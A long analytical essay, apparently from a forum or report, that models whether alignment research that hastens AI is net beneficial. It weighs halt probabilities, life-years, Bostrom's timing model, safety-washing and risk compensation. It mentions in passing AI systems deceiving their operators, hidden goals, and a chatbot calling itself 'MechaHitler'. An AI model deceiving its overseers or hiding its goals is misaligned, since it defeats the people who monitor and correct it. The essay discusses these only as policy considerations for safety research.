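Suppose that each extra year before dangerous AI arrives brings a probability h that development halts, and that a halt leaves a risk of q. Leaving all other preparation aside, a lost year costs

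c = h × (p − q).

With h = 2% and q = 10%, losing a year lowers the chance of survival by 0.02 × 85 = 1.7 percentage points on the pessimist's estimate and 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points on the moderate's. The example project adds 0.5 points but takes away half a year, so the pessimist expects a net loss of 0.35 points (0.5 − 0.85) and the moderate a net gain of 0.4 (0.5 − 0.1). They reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about p, although they agree about the project, the lost time, the chance of a halt and the risk after one.

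In log-odds, a halt is worth about 5.1 to the pessimist and 0.8 to the moderate, so the common factor no longer cancels. The break-even value of h is 1.2% a year for the pessimist and 10% for the moderate. If both also accepted a k of 0.10 for the research, the moderate's net gain would rise to about 1.5 points and the gap between them would widen further.

However, the pessimist's numbers have to be consistent. His p is supposed to include the chance of a halt. If a halt leaves a 10% risk, an overall risk of 95% is possible only if the total chance of a halt is below 5.6%, even if catastrophe is certain without one. At 2% a year, the total passes that limit in less than three years. If dangerous AI is ten years away and h is the same every year, h can't be higher than 0.57%. Losing a year then lowers the chance of survival by about half a percentage point, and the example project still raises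 it by about 0.26 points on balance, even on the pessimist's numbers. With a constant h, he can reach the break-even value of 1.2% only if he expects dangerous AI within about five years.

This constraint disappears if he is 95% sure of catastrophe only on condition that nobody halts development, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If h is 2% for ten years, the chance of a halt is about 18% and the overall risk is about 79%. Losing a year then lowers the chance of survival by 1.4 points, and the example project lowers it on balance, though only by about 0.2 points. The exception therefore works best for people who think superhuman AI is almost certainly fatal but see a real chance of preventing it. Someone who is equally hopeless about politics loses much less from a shorter timeline.

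### Whether a halt would come, and whether it would last

Some pessimists have acted as this model recommends. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI moved towards policy work in 2023 because politicians and the public were discussing extinction risk much more seriously. It expected that opinion would still have to shift further, but thought governments had become more likely to pass rules that would forestall unaligned, smarter-than-human AI. The public reaction to Coxon's resignation also suggests that opinion is shifting.

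Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2022 essay debated the practical obstacles. One gave policy a better than even chance of success if people tried it seriously. Even odds over 25 years, with the same chance each year, would mean an h of about 2.7%. Yudkowsky told him to start with an easier target and get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Others noted that the United States had once paused federal funding for such research but dropped the pause after three years. One said that a leading researcher had kept his funding throughout because officials decided that the pause didn't cover his work. Another commenter was more hopeful and pointed to tobacco, where about fifty years passed between the discovery that cigarettes cause cancer and bans on smoking. An average wait of fifty years means an h of 2%.

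These precedents make 2% look reasonable as a long-run average but are weak evidence about the next few years, which matter most if AI arrives as soon as Lifland and colleagues expect. One participant in the debate argued that AI might be easier to regulate than finance. If building the most advanced systems costs more than a billion dollars, there may be fewer than twenty companies to watch, and each has an incentive to report a rival that breaks the rules. Laws usually take years, but a frightening incident could speed them up, and such incidents become more likely as systems improve. An h of 1.2% does not seem far-fetched for a pessimist who expects dangerous AI within five years.

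A q of 10% is harder to defend, because it requires a halt to last. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a halt collapses and the original danger returns, and no danger otherwise. Then the pessimist's q is 47.5%, losing a year lowers the chance of survival by 0.95 percentage points, and the example project becomes very slightly worthwhile. The moderate's q is still 10%, so his verdict doesn't change. At h = 2%, the project becomes worthwhile for the pessimist when q rises above 45%.

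A halt could collapse because governments cheat or because the technology gets cheaper. One contributor to the 2022 debate worried that if AI needs little more than computing power, better hardware would eventually let anyone build it in a basement, where no regulator could find it. So he thought a lasting halt might have to limit chips as well as research. That would do more economic damage, and governments might be less willing to agree to it.

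A temporary halt could still lower the risk if people used the time well, but the strongest pessimists doubt that they would. A comment beneath MIRI's update quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he no longer expects this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30–50 years of hard work. He thinks it would first have to make people more intelligent, because its institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, a thirty-year halt that ended without such enhancement would barely reduce the risk, leaving q close to p. One advocate of a pause was more hopeful, supposing that delaying superintelligence from 2034 to 2100 would cut the risk from 50% to 30%. That still leaves q three times as high as in the example. With his numbers and h = 2%, each lost year would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

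The commenter who quoted Yudkowsky also saw a problem for h. If institutions can't judge alignment work, they can't judge a pessimist's claim that alignment is hard either. He therefore thought pessimists should offer other reasons for slowing down. This seems right, and it also applies to evidence from research. Officials are more likely to act on a demonstration they can understand than on a theoretical argument they have to take on trust.

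### Research that makes a halt more likely

So far the model has counted only one effect of the project on the chance of a halt, which is that it leaves less time for one to happen. But alignment research can also produce evidence that frightens people into halting. Each percentage point that the project adds to the chance of a halt raises the chance of survival by 0.85 points on the pessimist's estimates and 0.1 on the moderate's. The project had lowered the pessimist's estimate of survival by 0.35 points, so it breaks even for him if it makes a halt about 0.4 percentage points more likely. That is a large effect for one paper, but perhaps not for a project that catches a widely used system deceiving its operators.

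Faster progress can have the same effect by accident. MIRI named the release of ChatGPT among the developments that opened up public discussion of extinction. On Habryka's higher estimate, the release brought AI forward by 16 weeks, and at h = 2% there would have been a 0.6% chance of a halt in those weeks. If alarm over ChatGPT raised the total chance of a halt by more than that, the release made a halt more likely on balance. Nobody knows whether it did, but a pessimist who relies on the halt model has to count the effect of the alarm as well as the lost time.

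The type of research matters here. A test that exposes hidden goals gives regulators evidence to act on. A training method that suppresses visible misbehavior may leave them with less evidence, even if it makes the model somewhat safer. A technique that lowers risk by 0.5 percentage points without bringing dangerous AI any sooner still does net harm, by the pessimist's estimate, if it reduces the chance of a halt by more than 0.6 percentage points. For the moderate, the limit is 5 percentage points.

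### Ellen's case against safety work inside AI companies

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good. He gives four reasons. Safety methods can't keep up with the complexity of models that other engineers keep enlarging and connecting to the world. Methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies build products, and research into dangerous abilities can inspire others to create those abilities. Competition pushes companies towards commercial work, and they can order their safety staff to help with it. Looking serious about safety also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers, which Ellen calls "safety-washing".

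A critic observed that the difficulty of the research and competitive pressure could make the work useless but not harmful. Ellen agreed that difficulty could only push the benefit towards zero. In the terms used here, a d of zero does no harm by itself, so any harm has to come from safety work helping products, which adds to t, or from safety-washing, which lowers h.

Ellen's main argument is about safety-washing. He thinks safety teams can do almost nothing to make general-purpose systems safer at their present scale, but they do make companies look responsible. AI companies still depend on investors, customers and regulators, who will restrict them only if they see danger. So he thinks safety research blocks the one approach that might work, which is to stop companies from building ever larger systems for every possible use.

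If he is right that d is close to zero, even a tiny reduction in the chance of a halt makes the work harmful, for the moderate as well as the pessimist. But his argument depends heavily on d being that small. The critic thought that makeshift methods might keep AI under control long enough to get important safety research out of it, even if they would fail on much stronger systems. He also doubted that outsiders pay much attention to the quality of a company's safety team. A weaker team would reassure them nearly as well, so improving the team would increase real safety without adding much false confidence. He added that a team that monitors dangerous abilities properly could make a company look less safe. Ellen called the point about outsiders fair, but replied that even a monitoring team is good marketing, because it advertises how powerful the company's systems might become.

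Derek Shiller asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Shiller thought even a largely ceremonial safety job could be useful. He argued that safety researchers can see what the leading companies are doing and use that knowledge later, and that their colleagues will probably take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. If a company behaves recklessly, its employees can also leave a record of internal objections or go public, which outsiders can't do. Ellen answered that he would welcome safety staff who narrowed what the systems are for, as engineers do with other dangerous machines, but that company leaders would never allow it.

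Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, also disagreed with Ellen. Hilton thinks that working at a leading AI company can be the best step for some people, even in a role unrelated to safety. Ellen had complained that the organisation's job board advertised such roles, including IT support and product engineering, as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Ellen's complaint is stronger for these jobs than for safety research, because they plainly help the company grow, while any reduction in risk depends on what the person does with the experience afterwards. The organisation later removed a prompt-engineering job from the board.

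In the LessWrong discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one reader raised replaceability here too. He argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a safety job, the company will hire somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety. The safety-washing would continue almost unchanged, and the company would have one fewer person arguing that its product could kill everyone. He therefore recommended even capabilities jobs. Ellen answered that the decision shouldn't be purely individual. If the whole safety community refused to work for these companies and explained why, the public would notice, and he would rather see less talented and less reputable people take the jobs. Both can be right, as in the example of the five teams, because a single refusal changes almost nothing while a mass refusal might raise h.

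Ellen said that whistleblowing by safety researchers could change his mind, but in 2024 he knew of none who had exposed their employer. He urged them to reveal harms that courts could already act on, such as the use of copyrighted work without permission, rather than wait for proof of an extinction risk. The reader who defended taking the jobs thought that existing systems did not yet threaten humanity, so people would come forward later, when the danger was close. Ellen thought that would be too late because the companies would by then have the money and political power to resist.

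Coxon's resignation supports Shiller's position more than Ellen's. His warning, and Hubinger's public support for it, probably did more to raise h than the same words from outsiders would have. But Coxon was one researcher, and he spoke out as he left, while thousands of his former colleagues in the industry kept building the systems he had warned about.

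## When the years before a catastrophe count

So far, a lost year has mattered only because people would have used it to prepare. But the years before AI arrives are also worth living, even if catastrophe follows. A patient with an incurable illness still cares whether she has two years left or two and a half.

Setting the risk price of time, c, to zero isolates the effect of this consideration. Hastening AI then leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, and the only harm is the years of life people lose if the catastrophe comes sooner.

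### Half a year of ordinary life

Suppose AI will arrive in T years, and a catastrophe would kill everyone at that moment. If there is no catastrophe, an average living person has R years left after the arrival, and life is about as good as before. Without the project, her expected remaining life is

T + (1 − p)R.

The project moves the arrival to T − t and cuts the risk to p − d. If she survives, she has R + t years left from the earlier date, because she still dies of old age on the same day. Her expected remaining life is now

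(T − t) + (1 − p + d)(R + t).

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

change in expected life-years = d(R + t) − p·t.

Here d and p are fractions, so half a percentage point is 0.005. A lost year shortens her expected life by p years, because she misses that year only if there is a catastrophe. If she survives, she still lives through it, but after AI arrives instead of before. T drops out, so the result is the same whether AI is two years away or twenty.

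For the example project, let R be 40, about the average for people now alive. Both judges credit the project with 0.005 × 40.5, or about 0.20 years per person. The pessimist subtracts 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 years for the lost time, which leaves a net loss of about 0.27 years, or 100 days. The moderate subtracts only 0.10 years, which leaves a net gain of about 0.10 years, or 37 days. Over eight billion people, the pessimist estimates a loss of about 2.2 billion life-years and the moderate a gain of about 0.8 billion.

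The judges agree about d, t and c, and they don't need a view about politics, as they did in the halt model. They reach opposite verdicts only because they disagree about p. The pessimist expects the average person to get two years of life after AI arrives (5% of 40), so half a year before it arrives is a large part of the life she has left. The moderate expects her to get 32 years after it arrives. With d fixed at half a point, the verdict changes from positive to negative at p = 40.5%.

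| Break-even point | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest risk reduction that justifies losing half a year | 1.17 points | 0.25 points |
| Most time a half-point reduction can justify losing | 11 weeks | about a year |
| Fewest years a survivor must have left (R) | 94.5 | 19.5 |

The middle row matters most in practice, because half a year is a large value of t. If the project brings AI forward by only two weeks, the pessimist expects a gain of 0.16 years per person and the moderate 0.19. Christiano's estimate for the whole ChatGPT release is one to four weeks, well below the pessimist's limit of 11 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks includes values above and below that limit. So someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe can reject a project on these grounds only if it brings AI much closer or reduces risk very little.

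Dividing the loss by R + t puts it in the units of the basic formula. Missing a year of life has the same effect on the verdict as adding p/(R + t) to c, which is 2.3 percentage points a year for the pessimist and 0.5 for the moderate. The example project removes 1 point of risk for each year it takes away, so it is worthwhile on the moderate's numbers but not on the pessimist's. If lost preparation also adds risk, its c is added to these figures.

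The pessimist's problem remains even if research and lost preparation both act on log-odds, because the half-year of life lost in a catastrophe does not shrink as p nears 100%.

The calculation treats catastrophe as death for everyone, although p also covers futures in which people live on without control. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity and leaves the other half with ordinary lives, the gain from the project and the harm from lost time both fall by half, so the verdict stays the same.

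### If survivors live far longer

The pessimist's loss depends on life after AI being no better and no longer than life today. If life were just over twice as good, say because AI ended most illness and poverty, the example project would break even for him. Longer lives would have a much bigger effect.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of her condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and sets aside future generations and more exotic possibilities such as aliens or a simulated universe.

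His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly a worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and somebody who faced that risk for ever would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

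(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Even the pessimist's 95% passes this test, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, against 40 without AI.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the highest risk Bostrom's model accepts would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years today, the limit would be 67%.

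A research project doesn't choose between superintelligence now and never. It changes the date by days or months, so the relevant figure is the cost of one lost year when each survivor can expect L years after AI arrives. An earlier arrival takes a year of ordinary life from everyone, survivors included, because their L years simply begin sooner. But it also saves some of the people who would have died while waiting. The forum post *Guys I might be an e/acc* (the abbreviation stands for effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological progress) puts ordinary deaths at 60 million a year in a population of eight billion, or 0.75%. Each of those people would have a 1 − p chance of another L years. The cost of a lost year is therefore roughly

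1 − (1 − p) × 0.0075 × L.

At L = 1,400, bringing AI forward by a year reduces the average person's life expectancy by 1 − 10.5 × (1 − p) years. For the moderate this is −7.4, a gain of more than seven years. Bringing AI forward is beneficial in itself whenever p is below about 90%. The pessimist's p is still above that, so he expects a loss of 0.475 years of life for each year sooner that AI arrives. But he now values each percentage point of risk reduction at 14 years per person, so a reduction of about 0.02 points makes up for AI arriving half a year sooner.

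| Years each survivor can expect after AI arrives | Example project, pessimist | Example project, moderate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.02 years | +0.3 years |
| 200 | +0.5 years | +1.1 years |
| 1,400 | +6.8 years | +10.7 years |

The example project breaks even for the pessimist when survivors can expect about 96 years of life, far fewer than 1,400. Reaching 96 years would take a large advance in medicine but nothing close to immortality.

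Longer lives also change who gains from haste. With ordinary lifespans, old people have the most to lose from it, because they have few years left that a lower risk of catastrophe could protect. By the moderate's estimates, the example project harms anyone with fewer than 19.5 years to live. If AI ends ageing, old people gain the most from its early arrival, because they are the least likely to survive a delay. Bostrom therefore concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours haste.

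Better medicine without superintelligence would weaken this argument. If ordinary treatments reduced deaths to one person in 1,400 a year, an earlier AI would have hardly anyone to rescue, and the harm of losing a year would return to p, as with ordinary lifespans. Bostrom agreed, in reply to a reader who preferred freezing the dying to preserve them, that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would be a good reason to take longer over AI, but he thought few people would accept being frozen.

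### How many people die while the world waits?

Bostrom's own numbers are more favourable to haste than those above, because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before AI arrives, the constant death rate needed for an average of 40 remaining years. With 2.5% in place of 0.75%, haste is beneficial at any risk below 97%, the same limit as in the choice between now and never. Even the pessimist would then gain three quarters of a year for each year that AI came sooner.

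But people don't die at a constant rate. Most deaths come late in life, so far fewer than 2.5% of the people alive today will die next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the population. That rate will rise as the people now alive age, so 2.5% may be reasonable if AI is several decades away. If AI arrives within a few years, using 2.5% makes the estimated number of people saved by hurrying about three times too high.

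The difference has a large effect on how long his model recommends waiting. In his timing model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(death rate before AI − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before AI + speed of safety progress).

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a speed of about 0.105 in the formula. With Bostrom's death rate, the best launch risk is 18.6%, which is consistent with the eight-month wait in the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best launch risk is about 6%, which takes eleven years to reach. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will be older by then, but it would still be years.

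Waiting at all makes sense in this example only because safety progress is fast. Cutting a 20% risk by 10% a year lowers it by 2 percentage points in the first year, which is a high value of c. If safety work achieves nothing (c is zero), the best choice in the same table is to launch immediately at every risk from 1% to 95%, and never to launch at 99%.

The results are also sensitive to the assumption that a year of life many centuries from now is worth as much as a year today. Bostrom tests this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of each year by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. At 3%, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years now. The pessimist then loses about 0.3 years from the example project even though survivors live for centuries, while the moderate still gains about 0.15. The pessimist loses at any discount rate above about 1%. At 3%, the pessimist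 would gain only if life after AI were at least 2.6 times as good as life now.

So the prospect of very long lives removes the pessimist's objection only if he cares about distant centuries almost as much as the present, and many people probably don't. Bostrom also notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He tests a model in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before, which also makes waiting more attractive. If life after AI is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the best choice in the case with 20% risk and 10% progress changes from launching immediately to waiting about a year.

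The discount rate should not include the chance of dying before the benefits arrive, because p and the death rate already account for it. Some economists derive discount rates from these same dangers, so it is easy to count them twice by putting a rate from such a model into the formulas here. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), for example, derives discounting from individual mortality and the risk of human extinction, and concludes that acknowledging the extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. This is close to the pessimist's reasoning with ordinary lifespans, where a small expected future makes the present more important.

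Bostrom's most detailed model has two periods: the time before anyone can build the dangerous system, and a possible pause between building it and launching it. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists and then slowing down, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, an alignment project that shortens only the earlier period may do no harm. But the benefit depends on someone pausing. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is a few months ahead at most, so it has little room to wait unless its rivals wait too. He also lists many ways in which a badly run pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

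### Adding future generations

The calculation changes again if people who don't exist yet also count. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, keeps its present size for another million years. Survival is then worth about a million life-years for each person now alive, and the example project's risk reduction of half a percentage point is worth 5,000 life-years. The pessimist's lost half-year is still worth less than one life-year, so a risk reduction of about 0.00005 percentage points would outweigh it.

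A much shorter future would also change the pessimist's mind. With ordinary lifespans, he rejects the example project if only the lives of existing people count. He would accept it if humanity's survival led to more than 55 life-years, lived by people born later, for each person now alive. One more generation of the same size, living as long as people do now, would provide more than that. He can therefore reject the project only if he gives almost no weight to anyone born after AI arrives.

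If a high risk of extinction continued long after AI arrived, the expected future would be shorter, and Riley Harris concludes in a summary of a paper by David Thorstad that reducing today's risk would then be worth much less. But even with a 20% risk in every later century, the expected future is about 500 years, so reducing today's risk by half a percentage point would still outweigh the lost half-year several times over.

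When the future is large, the model reduces to the basic formula, d − c·t. The lost half-year of life hardly matters, but any preparation lost with it matters enormously. If c is 0.01, a hundredth of a percentage point per year, losing one year of preparation means losing 100 life-years for each living person in the million-year example. Counting future generations therefore removes one reason for opposing the example project, but it does not favour haste, and the project still does harm if c is above 1.

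| What counts | Highest c at which the example project is worthwhile, pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Survival alone | 1 | 1 |
| Existing people, ordinary lifespans | none (harmful even at c = 0) | 0.5 |
| Existing people, 1,400 years for each survivor | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| All generations for a million years | 1 | 1 |

Only the pessimist's entry with ordinary lifespans rules out the project at c = 0. In the other rows, his tolerance is almost the same as under the basic formula. The moderate's tolerance varies more because he thinks most people will live to enjoy whatever AI brings. If they can expect centuries of health, he has a reason to hurry that someone who cares only about humanity's survival does not have.

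Other writers have found the same gap between what is good for the living and what is good for humanity. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a 2021 forum essay by Binder, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. In a later debate about pausing AI, one participant guessed, with low confidence, that someone who counts all future generations should wait until another year of delay removes only 0.01–0.1 percentage points of risk. This threshold is above zero because a longer wait also exposes humanity to other catastrophes. For someone who counts only existing people, and thinks that extra centuries of life add less and less, the participant put the threshold at about 1 point. That is of the same order as the moderate's limit in the 1,400-year model,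 which is about 0.5 points.

### Life-years, deaths and what people want

The choice of unit can also determine the answer. *Guys I might be an e/acc* counts deaths. It assumes that AI is 40 years away, that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that a safe superintelligence would end death. The pause would then lead to 600 million more ordinary deaths but prevent an expected 400 million deaths from AI, so it appears to do net harm.

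A commenter objected that if only deaths are counted, delaying an inevitable extinction by ten years would only do harm, because it would add 600 million ordinary deaths, even though people would gain 80 billion years of life. The objection is sound, because counting deaths ignores time lived before a catastrophe, which is what the pessimist is worried about losing. If he counted only deaths, even he would approve of the example project, since it prevents about 40 million expected deaths from AI and, by bringing AI sooner, another 30 million ordinary ones. Counting life-years also reverses the result for the pause, unless each of the 200 million additional people who die would otherwise have lived for more than about 400 years, enough to outweigh the 80 billion years gained.

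Counting life-years has critics as well. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, saying that the calculation leaves out preferences such as people's wish for their children to have happy lives, their wish for the world not to end, and some people's wish to live in a world they understand.

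Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for children, which favours a later launch, but that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier one. In the paper he guesses that the two roughly cancel out. That answer works for relatives who are already alive but doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that that wish belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had planned but left out because the paper was already long.

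The omission matters a good deal. One reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every launch date in Bostrom's table moved back by at least four years. (The reader also found a slip in the table: with a 95% risk and 1% progress, the wait should be about 31 years and not 14.)

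Concern for humanity's future weakens Bostrom's case for speed, because a rushed launch puts future generations at risk. But it makes the example project more attractive to the pessimist, because the half-point of safety also protects those generations. A critic of Bostrom could therefore consistently oppose hurrying AI for its own sake and support alignment research that happens to hurry it a little, provided that c is low.

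### Are existing people the right scope?

Häggström finds it odd that Bostrom, who is known for emphasising the enormous number of people who might live in the future, now counts only those alive today. He accepts that Bostrom states this limitation clearly. But he suspects the disclaimer will let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers draw, and he fears what would happen if policymakers took the paper literally.

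Habryka attacked the premise itself in the forum discussion. He compared it to the outlook of a man who doesn't care how many others he kills to stay alive. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Another participant thought the comparison was unfair, because many altruistic people sincerely believe that helping existing people matters more than creating new happy people.

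Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the premise is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated truth, and that each part is worth studying separately. He added that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on today's population than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He said almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive would be happy until they died.

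The evidence on whether people care about future generations is mixed. A participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the plainest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Falling birth rates and high emissions also suggest that concern for posterity is weak. But even weak concern matters here, because counting one further generation is enough to reverse the pessimist's verdict on the example project. If people born later count half as much as people alive today, two generations are enough.

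Another reader found a troubling implication in a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk of catastrophe stand for the share of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for centuries. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. His reply limits what anyone can infer from the 97% figure, and also from the life-years formula. A project that adds 37 days to average life expectancy may still be wrong if it imposes a risk that people have not agreed to take.

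Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about this. Kulveit likewise complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options, and that the people who decide about AI will probably not be those with the best right to do so. Consent is harder to apply to a single research project, because nobody can hold a world vote on a paper that might bring AI two weeks closer. But a government could reasonably seek public support before funding a programme that might bring it half a year closer.

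## When research makes developers willing to release sooner

The models so far treat a project's risk reduction, d, and the time it removes, t, as separate inputs. But if a developer is holding a system back because it looks too dangerous, research that makes the system look safer also brings its release forward. The safety gain then causes the loss of time, and the more reassuring the result, the more time is lost.

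### Safety gains spent on speed

Suppose a developer releases a powerful system once it perceives that the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 10%. Its own safety work lowers this perceived risk by 5 percentage points a year, but it overlooks another 20 points of risk. The actual risk at release is therefore 30%.

Now suppose outside researchers reduce the system's risk by 5 percentage points and the developer notices the whole improvement. The developer's estimate of the risk falls to 10% a year sooner, so it releases the system a year sooner, and the actual risk at release is still 30%. Economists call this risk compensation, as when better brakes lead people to drive faster.

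The result is worse if the research looks more effective than it is. If it lowers perceived risk by 5 points but actual risk by only 2, the release still comes a year sooner, but the developer now underestimates the risk by 23 points, and the actual risk is 33%. If competition fixes the release date, the developer can't release earlier, and the same research lowers the actual risk to 28%.

| What the research does | What decides the date | Release | Actual risk at release |
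|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts perceived and actual risk by 5 points | threshold | a year earlier | 30% |
| Cuts perceived risk by 5 points, actual risk by 2 | threshold | a year earlier | 33% |
| Cuts perceived risk by 5 points, actual risk by 2 | competition | unchanged | 28% |
| Exposes 5 points of overlooked risk | threshold | a year later | 25% |
| Exposes 5 points of overlooked risk | competition | unchanged | 30% |

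A test that reveals danger does not make an AI system safer by itself, but it allows another year of work if the developer won't release a system that fails it. The test has no benefit if competition determines the release date.

The basic formula still applies, except that t now depends on how reassuring the research is. Let s be the number of points the research takes off perceived risk, a the number it takes off actual risk, and v the yearly fall in perceived risk. The time removed is s/v, so

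change in the probability of survival = a − c × s/v.

In the example, c is 5 because a year of the developer's work also lowers actual risk by 5 points. If that work is as superficial as the research, and removes only 2 points of actual risk for every 5 it appears to remove, c is 2 and the 33% in the table becomes 30%. Research does harm when a smaller share of its apparent benefit is real than for the work the developer would have done in the lost year.

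The example project removes 0.5 points of risk and brings the release forward by half a year. If perceived risk falls by 5 points a year, the project can only have that effect on the release date if the developer believes it removes 2.5 points, five times the real figure. At c = 5, it lowers the chance of survival by 2 points. If the developer judged the project's effect correctly, the release would come five weeks sooner and the risk at release wouldn't change. The pessimist and the moderate agree about this as long as they agree about c, even though the pessimist thinks the developer is overlooking 85 points of risk and the moderate thinks it is overlooking 10.

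Often nobody knows whether a safety threshold or competition will decide a release date. Research that lowers perceived risk by 5 points but actual risk by only 2 raises the risk at release by 3 points if the threshold decides, and lowers it by 2 if competition does. It is harmful on balance if the threshold has more than a 40% chance of deciding. Research that lowers actual risk as much as perceived risk never does harm in this example.

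### Problems that leaders can see

In a forum essay, Nathan Barnard worries, like Krueger, that partial progress makes a system worth deploying before it is safe. For example, a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies is not a profitable product until somebody fixes that fault. Companies may also hold back a system because their own staff don't want to die. But a company bears only a small part of the loss if humanity goes extinct, so it will accept more risk than society should. Research can lower the risk enough for the company to deploy the system while the risk is still far too high for everyone else.

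According to Barnard, the harm from research that makes developers willing to release sooner depends on whether safety is gradual or all-or-nothing. If safety is gradual, every bit of research helps, because a system whose goals are closer to ours does less damage. If it is all-or-nothing, extra research helps only when the total is already close to what the problem requires. When alignment is very hard, a little more research barely changes the chance of catastrophe, but it can still remove visible faults in weaker systems that would have kept companies cautious.

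In the threshold example, research of this kind might take 5 percentage points off perceived risk and nothing off actual risk, so the release would come a year sooner, with an actual risk of 35%. If success could go either way, the same work might take 15 points off actual risk, and the release would also come a year sooner, but with an actual risk of 20%. In Barnard's worst case, safety is all-or-nothing, the problem is very hard and needs new ideas about agency, and decision-makers don't realise how hard it is.

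Barnard expects companies to duplicate practical research more than theory, because a company can't keep the benefits of general theory to itself. That makes theory more likely to add something companies wouldn't have done anyway, but also more dangerous if it is the missing step that makes a nearly general AI profitable. He concludes that researchers should carry on despite the uncertainty, since stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A commenter thought stopping was often harder, because people's salaries come to depend on the programme, and Barnard accepted that this was reasonable.

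Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, divides problems by whether company leaders and officials can understand them. These people can see that a legible problem is unsolved and will probably hold a system back until it is solved, but they overlook illegible problems. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Suppose the 20 overlooked points were falling by 1 point a year as researchers worked on illegible problems. A 5-point improvement on legible problems would then bring the release forward to a date when developers still overlook 21 points, and the actual risk would be 31%. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, which is consistent with the test in the table that delays release.

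Several commenters doubted that leaders hold systems back at all. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if everybody could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. If they are right, work on legible problems is simply good, and exposing hidden ones achieves little. A third commenter worried instead that solutions to visible problems often make hidden ones worse, citing RLHF as the main example. That harm doesn't depend on how leaders react. Dai also gives what he takes to be Christiano's answer, that researchers may have to solve a visible problem in today's models before they can solve a hidden one in later models.

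### How much risk a developer accepts

The 10% threshold isn't arbitrary if developers act in their own interest. Binder's model of AI deployment works like Bostrom's timing model, but replaces ordinary deaths with a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which an aligned superintelligence would end. The best moment to deploy comes when the risk of misalignment has fallen to

background risk ÷ (background risk + speed of safety progress).

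If safety progress cuts the risk from deploying AI by about 10% a year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, humanity should deploy once the risk from AI falls to about 1%. A government that cares about its own survival and puts its chance of being destroyed in a war at 1.1% a year would deploy when the risk from AI is still about 10%.

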